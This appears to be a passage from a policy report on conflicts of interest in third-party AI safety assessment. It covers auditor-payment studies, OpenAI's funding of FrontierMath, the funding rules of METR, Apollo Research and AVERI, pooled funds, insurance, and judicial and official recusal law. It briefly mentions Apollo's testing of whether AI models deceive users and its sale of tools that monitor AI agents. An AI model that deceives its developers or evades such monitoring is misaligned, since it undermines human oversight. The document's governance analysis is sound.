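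Pollution has a true level that a second team can measure a few days later. A second team can also rerun a test of an AI model, but it cannot settle in the same way whether a developer's safety argument for that model is convincing. An AI regulator could therefore copy Gujarat's system for assigning and paying auditors much more easily than its checks on accuracy.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) measured personal and organisational influences together, using nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at almost 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations if a member of the team had inspected the same supplier before, and fewer when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer of its goods did. All the audits came from one large auditing company, so differences in strictness between companies cannot explain the difference between payers.

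The researchers did not assign auditors or payers at random, so this is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. Suppliers that paid for their own audits may have had better factories, and a returning auditor may find less because the supplier fixed the problems she found last time. Short and colleagues think returning auditors tend to look for the same things again and may grow too friendly with the managers. *Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014), which summarises an earlier version of the study, recommends rotating auditors. It also reports that training in auditing helped auditors find violations, while higher educational credentials made no significant difference.

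If both findings are right, neither test can replace the other. Rotating auditors still leaves the supplier paying for the audit, and the same auditor may well return even if someone else pays.

The AI equivalent of the buyer is a company that uses a developer's models. According to Fortune (2026), Miles Brundage expects that large businesses may demand audits before they buy AI models. The supplier study suggests that these businesses would get franker reports if they also paid for the audits.

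### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. More than 60 mathematicians contributed. To prevent leaks, contractors who wrote problems signed non-disclosure agreements and avoided online editing tools. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model, which by its account had solved just over 25 per cent of the problems. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) reported that earlier models had solved less than 2 per cent. Also on 20 December, a new version of Epoch's paper thanked OpenAI for its support, which the four earlier versions had not mentioned.

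*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a January 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, revealed that many of the contributing mathematicians had not known about the funding. The post also relayed a claim that OpenAI could see the problems and answers. Epoch AI confirmed most of this. Its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI had the solutions to all of them except a reserved set of 50, which Epoch was still completing. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

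The disclosure was late partly because the contract required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before revealing OpenAI's involvement publicly. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement but received it only ahead of the o3 announcement. The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but Epoch told only some of them. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote in reply to the LessWrong post that "we should have negotiated harder" and called the lack of openness a mistake.

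Besiroglu added that OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. Several commenters replied that even a written agreement would not be enough, because OpenAI could keep the problems out of its training data and still use them to compare versions of a model, then develop whichever scored best. Another commenter quoted Epoch's lead mathematician, who believed OpenAI's score was legitimate but could not vouch for it until Epoch had tested o3 on problems OpenAI had not seen.

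A test of individuals would have missed all of this. An Epoch researcher with no shares in OpenAI and no friends there would still have been working on a benchmark that OpenAI owned. A conscientious researcher could not have solved the problem by disclosing the funder, because Epoch had agreed by contract not to name it. An assessing organisation should refuse any contract that lets a developer decide when the public learns who is paying.

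It is hard to tell how much Epoch depended on OpenAI's money. A commenter on the LessWrong post estimated that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million. The largest donation that Epoch lists for 2024 is about $4.1 million. If that donation and the OpenAI contract had been Epoch's only income that year, OpenAI's share would have been between 9 and 33 per cent. The low figure is just within the stricter audit limit, and the high figure is more than three times that limit. Epoch had other income too, so the true share was probably lower. Epoch now publishes the size of its larger donations but not what its clients pay, so outsiders still cannot calculate the share properly.

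In other respects Epoch has become much more open. It now lists on its website most paid work worth $30,000 or more, including two projects for OpenAI in 2026, and promises to disclose any research sponsorship or data access agreement with industry. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) also states alongside the results that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. This notice is necessary because the same page describes most of the problems as "private", which a reader might take to mean that no developer has seen them.

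Epoch AI also invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares, as part of a diversified portfolio. It reasons that the shares will gain value in the situations where its work matters most. That is sensible for a research group that needs money when AI advances quickly, but uncomfortable for anyone who judges those companies' products. Unlike Tomás, the organisation cannot hand the work to a colleague.

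### Funding policies at METR, Apollo Research and AVERI

METR relies on donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. To avoid indirect influence, it refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it cannot resolve.

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their users and developers, thinks evaluators should charge. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo generally asks for a fair market price but refuses any payment that depends on the result. It also turns down other grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and it recuses staff who have a financial interest in them. The case for charging, which FAR.AI also makes, is reasonable because when a charity tests a rich company's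 product for free, its donors are subsidising the company.

But Apollo has since acquired other commercial interests. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. It raised money from private investors and set up a separate team to sell tools that monitor AI agents, first to companies that develop or use the most advanced agents. It also said it would continue to evaluate frontier AI companies' models.

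If a developer buys Apollo's monitoring tool, Apollo could lose a customer as well as a contract by giving that developer an unfavourable evaluation. Apollo might also have to judge safeguards that include its own product. Apollo has reserved board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put its mission first. That should help with pressure from investors, but a rule against selling the tool to companies under evaluation would address the conflict of interest more directly.

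AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a non-profit that Miles Brundage co-founded to promote the auditing of frontier AI. It is mainly a think tank, though it plans some pilot audits. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage names its funders and says that none provides a majority of its money. This limit is much looser than those in financial auditing, since a single donor could provide 49 per cent. Several donors are current or former employees of frontier AI companies, though not executives. Brundage told Fortune that these people "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability.

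| | METR | Apollo Research | AVERI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money from developers | Has accepted none | Charges market rates for evaluations | Lists no developer among its funders |
| Donations from developers' employees | Refuses them | Its published norms do not cover them | Accepts them from non-executives |
| Free use of developers' models | Accepts it | Its published norms do not cover it | Five developers have offered it |
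| Private investors | None | Yes | None |

Of the three, METR has the strictest policy on money and is the best placed to publish a harsh report without losing income. But its policy cannot remove its reliance on free tokens and access. It also depends on donors to pay staff who could otherwise work for the developers, as Barnes acknowledges. AVERI would be in a harder position if it moved from pilots to regular audits, because employees who donate may also own shares in the companies it would audit. One of its funders, the AI Underwriting Company, works on insurance for AI and could benefit if audits became common. That interest might make AVERI too keen on auditing in general, but gives it no obvious reason to favour one developer.

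### The argument for testing organisations

The Gujarat experiment strongly supports the claim that an organisation's position can bias its findings even when its staff have no personal ties. Defenders of developer-paid assessment reply that assessors depend on their reputations, so a firm that flattered one client would soon lose the others. But reputation protects the public only if clients want accurate reports. Where clients want lenient ones, a firm can gain business by being known for leniency, as it could in Gujarat. Reputation may also do little to restrain new firms. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) notes that the specialist firms entering AI compliance lack the "reputational bonds" of established financial gatekeepers.

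An organisation can partly solve the problem by rearranging its own staff, although the argument also assumes that it cannot. Duflo and colleagues cite research on a credit rating agency whose internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team closer to the business side. Keeping assessors away from the people who win contracts therefore seems to help. This separation is harder in an organisation with a dozen employees, who all know which client pays most of their salaries.

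Outsiders can check an organisation's fees more easily than a person's friendships or hopes of a future job, because fees appear in accounts. This is a further argument for testing the organisation, but it does not extend to free tokens, which have no agreed value, or to access, which has no price. An organisation may also have promised to keep even a simple payment secret, as the FrontierMath contract shows. Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, as well as standard terms that would prevent developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. Without a duty to disclose, an organisation-level test would work only on organisations that were already open about their funding.

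Finally, the test is workable only if enough organisations can pass it, and this is the weakest part of the argument. A 10 per cent limit today would exclude nearly every specialist that depends on developers' fees. The work would go to government institutes, charities and large consultancies whose size hides their dependence. Tech Policy Press considers philanthropic funding too unpredictable and too small to support the field. A regulator could still require organisations to publish their fee shares now, and could ban secret contracts and payments that depend on the result. It should introduce a numerical limit only when assessors have another source of income.

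### Changing who pays

A pooled fund would provide that income. In Kalkar and colleagues' version, the law would require AI companies to pay into a common fund according to the size and complexity of the work their systems need. A separate administrator would choose the assessing organisation, assign it to a developer and pay it. Neither developers nor assessors would help govern the administrator.

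Organisations would compete for each assessment by submitting a plan of the tests they intended to run. The administrator would reject technically inadequate plans before comparing costs. If several organisations qualified, it could rotate the work among them. A developer could object to an assessor that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but could not choose a replacement. The fund would pay the assessor as it completed agreed stages of the work, and would pay no more for a favourable result or a longer list of failures.

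This plan assigns and pays assessors as the Gujarat experiment did. It also includes a protected reserve for repeat assessments, which neither the companies nor the original assessors could veto, and a separate oversight body would review the quality of a sample of the work. These checks are essential because without them an assigned assessor could do a cheap, careless job and still collect the fee.

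Tech Policy Press published a simpler proposal in July 2025, in which companies would pay 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund. The largest developers would each pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. The companies would set up the fund themselves, with help from the industry's Frontier Model Forum. That could happen much sooner than a new law, but a developer that disliked the results could stop contributing. Meta's Oversight Board illustrates the risk. Kalkar and colleagues report that Meta put an initial $130 million for the board into an irrevocable trust, yet the board still relies on Meta for further money.

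Even a compulsory fund would get most of its money from a few companies. If developer A contributed 35 per cent of the fund, it would in a sense provide 35 per cent of every assessor's fees. This matters much less than direct payment, because developer A could not withhold the money or give it to a more agreeable firm. A fee-dependence test should therefore count the money that a developer controls, wherever it comes from.

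Under a fund, assessors would depend on the administrator instead, and might hesitate to criticise a developer the administrator favoured. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a publicly accountable body approve the fund's budget and fees, and that an independent auditor examine its accounts every year. A fund would also leave developers in control of access to their models and staff. It could pay assessors for time spent waiting for documents, but assessors would need a legal right to the documents to make a developer hand them over.

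The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to plans in which developers select and pay the organisations that certify them. It would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, which would put the insurer's own money at stake. Suppose an insurer covers up to $1 billion of damage and the true chance of a full claim is 2 per cent a year. It needs an annual premium of at least $20 million to break even. If a lenient assessor persuades it that the chance is only 0.5 per cent, it may charge $5 million and lose an average of $15 million a year. The insurer would bear that loss itself, whereas an assessor chosen by the public loses little when a developer misleads the public.

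Insurers may also pay for safety work that no single developer would fund. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of fire insurance. A fire-resistant house protects the houses around it, and a company that insures the whole neighbourhood gains from all of that protection. An insurer with several AI developers as customers might fund research into better safeguards for the same reason.

The proposal depends on insurers being able to judge the risk, and at present they mostly can't. CSIS, a Washington think tank, explains in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether their customers' claimed safeguards exist. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no reliable way to verify their customers' security. Insurers would therefore need to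 hire assessors, at least at first, and those assessors would need the same access to developers as before.

Insurance is also least suited to the worst risks. An insurer that covers up to $1 billion of damage has no financial reason to distinguish a $2 billion disaster from a $200 billion one. Because disasters are rare, insurers have little experience to base a price on, and those facing competition may charge too little and hope that nothing happens for several years. Developers would presumably choose their insurers, and could look for one that asked few questions.

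A pooled fund is the better choice for the next few years because it has experimental support and does not require insurers to price risks they cannot yet see. Insurance could supplement the fund later by giving someone other than the developer a reason to want accurate reports, though not necessarily a reason to publish them. An insurer can use an assessment to set its premium and keep the assessment confidential, so the public might learn only that the developer was insured.

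## Recusal of judges and public officials

The legislators and judges who developed the rules of recusal could concentrate on the person who decides the case, because courts do not earn their income from the people who appear before them. If a judge has a disqualifying tie, she steps aside and a colleague, who is not assumed to share the tie, takes over. Such rules would deal easily with Tomás and his shares. They were not designed for someone like Priya, whose employer depends on the developer's fees, but several leading cases concern a judge's tie to an organisation and therefore bear on her position too.

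### The federal rule for US judges

Federal judges in the United States swear to "administer justice without respect to persons", an oath set out in the U.S. Code's *Oaths of justices and judges*. The general standard for disqualification, in section 455, requires a judge to step aside from any proceeding in which "his impartiality might reasonably be questioned". The test is how the situation would look to a reasonable outsider who knew the facts, so a judge may have to step aside even if he is confident that he would be fair.

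Section 455 also lists situations in which a judge must step aside whatever an outsider would think. They include personal bias about a party, personal knowledge of disputed facts and earlier work on the same matter as a lawyer. A judge must also step aside if a former colleague worked on the matter while they practised law together. This rule imputes the colleague's conflict to the judge but not to the rest of the court, so other judges there can still hear the case.

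A judge may not hear a case if he knows that he, his spouse or a minor child in his household has a financial interest in a party, and any ownership counts, "however small". Before 1974 the threshold was a "substantial interest". Under the stricter wording, no one has to argue about how much money would sway a particular judge.

The recusal rule can also produce odd results. Judge Carl Barbier, who handled the litigation over the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, had lent money to Halliburton and Transocean by buying their debentures, a kind of corporate debt. *Ethics. To recuse or not?* explains that an appeals court did not require him to step aside because he was a lender rather than an owner. A single share in either company would have disqualified him. A judge with a large loan to a company can therefore stay on a case that a judge with $100 of its shares must leave, unless the outcome could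 substantially affect the value of the loan.

Under section 455, whether a relative outside the household disqualifies a judge depends mainly on the relative's role. The rule covers anyone within the third degree of relationship to the judge or the judge's spouse, including nieces, uncles and great-grandparents, and the spouses of those relatives. A judge must step aside if any of them is a party, runs a party, acts as a lawyer in the case or is likely to be an important witness. For example, a judge would have to step aside if a niece were the defendant's finance director, but not normally if she only owned a few of its shares. AEF-1's recusal rule for AI assessors covers only the immediate family.

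Shares held through a mutual fund do not count as a judge's financial interest unless the judge helps to manage the fund. Holding office in a charity does not give a judge a financial interest in the shares the charity owns.

The parties may agree to keep a judge whose only ground for disqualification is a general appearance of bias, if he first explains it fully on the record, but they may not waive any of the specific grounds. This restriction would matter even more in AI assessment, where the developer is usually the only party present and has no reason to object to an assessor who might favour it. The people who will rely on the report are not asked, so they cannot consent.

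Since 1988, section 455 has also allowed a judge to resolve some conflicts by selling shares. If he has already spent substantial time on a case when he discovers that he or his family owns shares in a party, he can sell them and continue, unless the outcome could substantially affect the holding. The exception is meant for small holdings that a judge has forgotten, and an assessor like Tomás, with twice his annual salary in one company, would be unlikely to qualify.

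Judges have a duty to keep track of their own finances, and many have neglected it. In 2021 James Grimaldi, Coulter Jones and Joe Palazzolo of the *Wall Street Journal* reported that 131 federal judges had heard 685 cases since 2010 involving companies in which they or their families held shares. Their contested rulings favoured the family's financial interest about two-thirds of the time. This is weak evidence of bias, since large companies win many motions anyway, but the number of violations is striking for such a simple rule. The reporters could count them only because judges must file financial disclosures, which Congress required the courts to put online in 2022 in response. Outsiders have no comparable record for most AI assessors, so a ban on share ownership would depend almost entirely on what assessors told their employers.

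### Judges with ties to another organisation

In 1982 Judge Robert Collins ruled that John Liljeberg owned a company that held a state permit for a new hospital in Kenner, Louisiana. Liljeberg had been negotiating to buy land for the hospital from Loyola University. The deal was worth several million dollars to Loyola and would have increased the value of its adjoining land, but it depended on Liljeberg controlling the permit. Collins was a Loyola trustee and regularly attended meetings where the board discussed the negotiations. The losing side learned of this ten months after an appeals court upheld the judgment.

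In *Liljeberg v. Health Services Acquisition Corp* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out the judgment by five votes to four. Loyola was not a party to the case, and counsel pointed out that nobody had mentioned the university's land or its interest during the trial. Another judge had found that Judge Collins forgot about Loyola's interest before the trial began. The majority thought neither point was enough to save the judgment. A reasonable person who knew that Collins attended those meetings would expect him to know about the deal, and that expectation alone was enough to damage confidence in the judgment. All four dissenters replied that a judge cannot violate the general standard through a tie he does not know about.

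The majority had the better argument, at least for designing a rule for assessors. If forgetting were a defence, a judge who took little interest in his own conflicts would be safer than one who kept careful records. Outsiders would also have to prove what he remembered, which they can rarely do.

A violation does not automatically cancel a judgment. The majority weighed the risks of injustice to the parties, injustice in other cases and damage to public confidence. It faulted Collins for not disclosing the tie even after he read the board's minutes in March 1982, when there was still time to seek a new trial. The final ruling came more than six years after the trial. Correcting an AI assessment after that long would be too late, since developers would have replaced the model many times and its users would already have suffered any harm.

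The House of Lords went further in a case about Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former military ruler. Spain wanted Britain to extradite him on charges that included torture and murder. In November 1998 five law lords, who then formed the United Kingdom's highest court, decided by three to two that he had no immunity from arrest. Amnesty International had permission to take part in the appeal and argued against him. Pinochet's lawyers later learned that Lord Hoffmann, one of the majority, was an unpaid director and the chairman of Amnesty International Charity Limited, which carried out Amnesty's charitable work.

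Before the House of Lords decided *In re Pinochet* (1999), courts had automatically disqualified judges only for being parties or for having financial or property interests. In 1852, for instance, the House of Lords set aside a decision by the Lord Chancellor because he owned shares in the canal company that had won. Hoffmann had no money at stake, and nobody accused him of actual bias, but Lord Browne-Wilkinson extended automatic disqualification to a judge who promotes a cause together with one of the parties. He reasoned that civil litigation usually concerns money, but this case concerned whether Pinochet would stand trial, and Amnesty wanted him to.

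Amnesty's legal structure did not keep Hoffmann's vote from being set aside. Amnesty International (1998) stated that the charity "operates independently of Amnesty International Ltd", the company that did the rest of Amnesty's work. But Amnesty's executive committee members were the charity's only members and could remove its directors, and the charity commissioned its work from the other company. The charity had also counted as its own work a publication on Chile that referred to a report calling for human rights offenders there to face justice. Browne-Wilkinson treated the whole group as parts of one movement.

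If the same reasoning applied to AI assessors, a tie to a developer would still count if it ran through a foundation or subsidiary. An assessor who sat on the board of a charity that a developer controlled would have to recuse herself from assessing that developer's models, even if the charity paid her nothing and had its own bank account.

Browne-Wilkinson was careful to limit the decision. Three facts were critical: Amnesty was a party, it had joined the case to argue for a particular result, and Hoffmann was a director of a closely allied charity that shared its aim. Judges could still hear cases involving charities they supported in more ordinary ways. This distinction between an active role and general sympathy also helps with the problem of shared beliefs in AI assessment. An assessor should not assess a developer's models while helping to run a campaign against that developer, but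 need not step aside merely for agreeing with the campaign.

The Lords ordered a new hearing before different judges of their own rather than refer the case to another institution, because even the four original judges with no disqualifying tie had already made up their minds. Seven judges, none of them from the first panel of five, heard the case, and their judgment, *Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis and Others, Ex Parte Pinochet* (1999), followed in March. Six of them rejected Pinochet's claim to immunity, though only for torture after December 1988, and Lord Goff dissented. Thirteen judges took part in the three hearings.

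### Campaign money and the choice of judge

In 2002 a West Virginia jury ordered the coal company A.T. Massey to pay $50 million to Hugh Caperton and his businesses. Before the appeal reached the state's highest court, Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, spent about $3 million to help a lawyer named Brent Benjamin win a seat on it. This was more than all of Benjamin's other supporters spent combined. Benjamin won, repeatedly refused to step aside from the case, and twice joined a 3–2 majority that overturned the award.

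In *Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that due process required Benjamin to withdraw because a person with a stake in the case had a "significant and disproportionate influence" in placing him on the court when the case was pending or imminent. Caperton did not have to prove that Benjamin was biased or that the money had won him the election. The majority compared the danger of judging one's own cause to the danger that arises when "a man chooses the judge in his own cause" without the other side's consent.

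Chief Justice John Roberts, in dissent, listed 40 questions that this test left unanswered, such as how much spending is disproportionate and whether a trade association's money counts. He had a point, because *Caperton* requires a judgement about degree every time, unlike the rule on shares, which ignores degree and is therefore easy to apply. The majority replied that the facts were extreme and that few cases would resemble them.

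When the West Virginia court reheard the case without Benjamin, it ruled for Massey by four votes to one. Recusal did not change the winner, but it meant the case was decided by judges whom Caperton's opponent had not spent millions to elect.

A developer that commissions its own assessment has far more influence over the assessor than Blankenship had over the judge. Blankenship could only try to persuade voters, whereas the developer picks the assessor, negotiates the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm again. The due process clause does not govern such private contracts. But if $3 million of campaign spending creates an intolerable risk of bias in a judge with a fixed term, the power to hire and replace an assessor seems to create at least as great a risk.

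### Officials who recently worked for a developer

Staff at a government AI institute are subject to other rules. Under section 208 of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, a federal official commits a crime if she takes part personally and substantially in a particular matter in which she knows she has a financial interest. The interests of her spouse, minor children and business partners count as hers, as do those of any organisation in which she serves as an officer, director, trustee or employee, and of anyone with whom she is negotiating about a job. An archived official summary, *18 U.S.C. § 208*, explains that there must be a "close causal link" between the matter and the effect on the asset.

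Section 208 thus attributes an organisation's interests to the person, but not the reverse. If an official sits on a university's board, the section treats the university's financial interest in a grant as hers but not as her colleagues', so any of them may decide the grant.

Section 208's list does not include former employers, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *Personal and business relationships* (2025) partly addresses them. An official has a "covered relationship" with anyone she worked for during the past year. If that former employer is a party to a specific matter, and a reasonable person who knew the facts would question her impartiality, she should stay out of the matter unless her agency authorises her to take part.

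Nadia, a hypothetical official, left an AI developer eight months ago to join a US government AI institute. The developer is still a private company. The institute has agreed to test the developer's new model before release and wants her to lead the work.

If Nadia has sold all her shares and has no plans to return, section 208 does not stop her, but the one-year rule probably does for another four months. The regulation gives the example of an engineer who has just left his job as vice president of an electronics company to join the Federal Aviation Administration. He has cut all financial ties with the company, but reasonable people would still question his impartiality if he helped to administer a contract on which it was a subcontractor. Nadia may have been less senior than a vice president, but a decision about the developer's main product is likely to matter more to the developer than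 one subcontract would to the electronics company.

The institute could still authorise Nadia to do the work if its interest in her doing it outweighed the doubts people would have. It may consider how sensitive the matter is, how much discretion she would exercise, how hard it would be to give the work to someone else and whether it could adjust her duties. In another of the regulation's examples, a new employee of the Securities and Exchange Commission used to work for a brokerage house. The Commission might have to keep him out of an insider trading investigation into that firm, but could let him review one of its routine filings. Similarly, Nadia might explain to colleagues how the developer's systems work or check that it has supplied the promised documents, while someone else judges whether its safeguards are adequate.

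Under the regulation, Nadia's reputation for honesty is irrelevant to these decisions. The test depends on her position, so her managers do not have to rank their staff by character. The regulation also states that it should not be read as requiring employees to step aside because of their political, religious or moral views. Nadia may therefore believe that advanced AI is extremely dangerous, or that the danger is exaggerated, and still do her job.

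Her position is much worse if she has kept her shares. The institute cannot use the one-year rule's authorisation procedure to permit something that section 208 forbids. She would have to sell them, stay out of the matter or obtain a written waiver in advance. The ethics regulations exempt holdings of up to $15,000 in the publicly traded shares of the parties to a specific matter, but her shares are not publicly traded. A waiver for an ordinary employee depends on whether the interest is too small to be likely to affect her work, not on how rare her expertise is.

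Expertise does count for outside experts who serve part-time on federal advisory committees, because the official who appoints them may certify that the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict of interest. An institute could therefore find it easier to take advice from a shareholder than to employ one as a tester. That seems right, since an adviser's colleagues can discount her advice, while a lead tester may be the only person who sees the raw results.

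Nadia would have to wait longer if the developer had given her an unusual payment when she left. *Extraordinary payments from former employers*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, bars an official for two years from specific matters in which the payer is a party. This is an earlier version of the rule, which now refers to "covered payments". The two years start when she receives the payment, so she would have 16 months left. The rule might well apply if, because she was going to work for the government, the developer let her keep options she would normally have forfeited.

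| Nadia's task | She has sold her shares | She still has shares |
|---|---|---|
| Testing her former employer's model | Recusal for four more months, unless the institute authorises her | A crime, unless she first sells or obtains a waiver |
| Testing a rival's model | Generally allowed | Not allowed without a waiver if the result would directly and predictably affect her shares |
| Drafting standards for all kinds of AI developers | Allowed | Probably allowed, but not if the standards target a few developers |
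| Testing a developer with which she is negotiating about a job | Not allowed without a waiver | Not allowed without a waiver |

The one-year limit is easy to administer but can end too soon. Four months from now, Nadia could be free to assess a monitoring system she designed herself. The regulation also has a catch-all for circumstances it does not list. Its example is a defence official who is testing a jet engine made by a business that her lifelong best friend runs. A conscientious official would also use the catch-all for her own old work after the year was up, but a careless one would not.

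These rules never prevent the institute from testing the model. If Nadia steps aside, her colleagues do the work. If none of them has the skills, the institute lacks qualified staff but may still legally do the testing.

### Why institutions are seldom disqualified

Duane Larkin, a doctor in Wisconsin, argued that a whole institution should be disqualified from judging him. The state's medical board had investigated him and then planned a hearing on whether to suspend his licence, and Larkin said it could not fairly judge evidence it had gathered against him. The US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975). Courts presume that officials are honest, and someone who objects must show more than that one body both investigates and decides. The opposite rule would have made many government agencies unworkable.

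The ruling suggests that a public AI regulator could test a model and later decide whether to restrict it without being disqualified solely for doing both. But this protection doesn't extend to an institution with a financial stake, which the Court listed among the situations where the risk of bias is too high.

Two years earlier, in *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), the Court had upheld a finding that financial interest disqualified an entire board. Alabama's optometry board consisted only of optometrists in private practice, and it proposed to revoke the licences of optometrists who worked for companies. Had it succeeded, nearly half the optometrists in the state would have been barred from practice, and the board's members would probably have profited. Replacing one member would not have solved the problem, because the others had the same interest.

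The nearest equivalent to fee dependence is *Ward v. Village of Monroeville* (1972). The mayor of Monroeville, Ohio, was responsible for the village's finances and also judged traffic cases. He kept none of the fines, but they went to the village, and in 1964 his court brought in about $23,600 of its $46,400 revenue, or 51 per cent. The US Supreme Court held that a defendant was entitled to a judge without this temptation. In *Dugan v. Ohio* (1928), by contrast, it had accepted a mayor as judge because he received a fixed salary and had little executive power, although fines from his court also went to the city.

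Priya's firm gets 70 per cent of its income from one developer, well above Monroeville's 51 per cent. If she is a junior tester on a fixed salary, she is more like the mayor in *Dugan*. The director who signs the report and also has to balance the firm's budget closely resembles the mayor of Monroeville. The cases do not set a percentage at which dependence becomes unacceptable, and a village gains from convictions, whereas Priya's firm gains from leniency. Still, courts have found a disqualifying conflict in an organisation's income even when the judge received none of it personally.

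Sometimes everyone who could decide a case has a stake in it. In the late 1970s Congress blocked or reduced four annual pay rises for senior officials, including federal judges, and a group of judges sued. Every federal judge stood to gain or lose from the outcome. In *United States v. Will* (1980) the Supreme Court applied the rule of necessity, under which a judge with a conflict may sit if the case could not otherwise be heard. English courts had recognised the rule by 1430, and the justices found that Congress had not meant section 455 to abolish it. They upheld two of the pay measures and struck down the other two.

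Courts do not always invoke necessity to let conflicted judges hear a case. In May 2025, five of the nine Supreme Court justices recused themselves from *Baker v. Coates*, a copyright claim involving Penguin Random House, which had published books by several of them. The Court needs six justices to hear a case, so the lower court's decision stood. This was tolerable because other judges had already ruled on the case.

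### Judges compared with AI assessors

Some writers on AI already borrow from adjudication. Kalkar and colleagues endorse recusal for shareholders, and the Institute for Law & AI likens assessors to referees. American law also offers the example of arbitrators, who judge disputes for fees paid by the parties and often come from the industry in question.

In *Commonwealth Coatings Corp. v. Continental Casualty Co.* (1968), a painting subcontractor lost an arbitration and then learned that the supposedly neutral arbitrator, an engineering consultant, had earned about $12,000 from the main contractor over several years, some of it for work on the projects in dispute. The Supreme Court set the award aside. Justice Hugo Black wrote that courts should, if anything, guard arbitrators' impartiality more carefully than judges', because arbitrators have great freedom and courts can seldom review their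 decisions. Justice Byron White agreed with the result but rejected the comparison. White argued that arbitrators are useful because they know the business, so the law should expect them to have some ties and require them to disclose the significant ones.

White's description fits AI assessors, who learn their trade mainly from the companies they assess. Black's worry also applies to them, since a developer can release a model based on a report that no higher body will review. But arbitration has a protection that most AI assessments lack, because the two sides usually choose the neutral arbitrator together or let an institution do it, and each has a reason to look into the arbitrator's past. In both *Liljeberg* and *Pinochet*, the losing side brought the conflict to court. When a developer commissions an assessment, the people who might suffer from a lenient report have no lawyer reading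 it and may not know it exists.

Replacements are also much harder to find for AI assessors than for judges. The House of Lords could use thirteen judges on *Pinochet*, while METR's pilot at Anthropic relied on one employee. A court that loses a judge usually has another who can read the same papers and apply the same law, so it can recuse a judge over a single share with little disruption. An evaluation firm may have only one specialist in a subject. It would be reasonable to apply the courts' strict rule to any assessor who controls the conclusions, and something like the federal authorisation procedure to scarce specialists. Someone outside the project would then have to write down why the specialist's help was worth the conflict and which tasks she could not work on.

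The differences in pay and tenure are more serious. Federal judges hold office for life unless Congress removes them, and the Constitution forbids Congress to cut their pay, so they do not need repeat business from a party they rule against. A commercial assessor hopes that her client will return, and so would any colleague who replaced her.

Section 208 offers a way to include this dependence in a test of the individual. If an official also works for an outside organisation, she must treat that organisation's financial interests as her own. This rarely matters in government, because few officials have a second employer with money at stake. If the same rule applied to private assessors, it would attribute the firm's interest in the developer's fees to every employee of the firm. Priya and all her colleagues would fail the personal test even if they owned no shares. The rule would then in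 effect be an organisational test, and any regulator that copied it would have to decide how much fee income to tolerate or disqualify every assessor whom a developer pays.

Developers and assessing organisations may invoke necessity because experts are scarce. The argument is sometimes sound. If the only three people who understand a safeguard all used to work for its maker, an assessment that includes one of them is better than none. But in *Will* the Constitution had given the dispute to the federal courts, and every federal judge had a stake in it. An AI developer can usually find another assessor or give a government institute access. It can also create a shortage by refusing access to every firm except the one it prefers. A regulator should therefore accept a plea of necessity only if the developer has offered the same access to assessors without the conflict and they could not do the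 work.

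## When one person's conflict disqualifies the whole firm

When a judge steps aside because of a conflict, the court can still hear the case. In a law firm, one lawyer's conflict often means that every colleague must refuse the work too, under a rule called imputation. US rules for financial auditors extend the conflicts of some people, but not others, to the whole firm, and government contracting has separate rules for the company and its employees. Evaluation firms resemble these businesses more than they resemble courts, since they sell expert work and share the proceeds.

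### Law firms as a single lawyer

Each US state sets its own rules for lawyers, usually by adapting the American Bar Association's Model Rules. Under the association's *Rule 1.10* (2023), lawyers in a firm may not knowingly represent a client if a conflict of interest would bar any one of them, practising alone, from doing so. The official comments, which Reed Smith's *Ethical Quandaries in Legal Practice* (2024) reprints, start from the premise that a firm is "essentially one lawyer" in matters of loyalty.

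Suppose a lawyer spent two years defending a chemical company, and one of her partners now wants to sue it over the same plant. She knows which documents worry the company and how much it would pay to settle. Her partner might never ask her about it, but the company can't verify that, and it would have been less frank with her if it had expected her partner to sue. The rule therefore disqualifies the whole firm without any proof that the two partners talked.

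The rule that one lawyer's conflict disqualifies the whole firm applies to firms of any size. Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly's *Mid engagement conflicts lateral hires firm mergers* (2020) points out that a firm with 1,500 lawyers is treated the same as a firm with three, so a partner's conflict in San Francisco extends to her partners in Boston and Miami.

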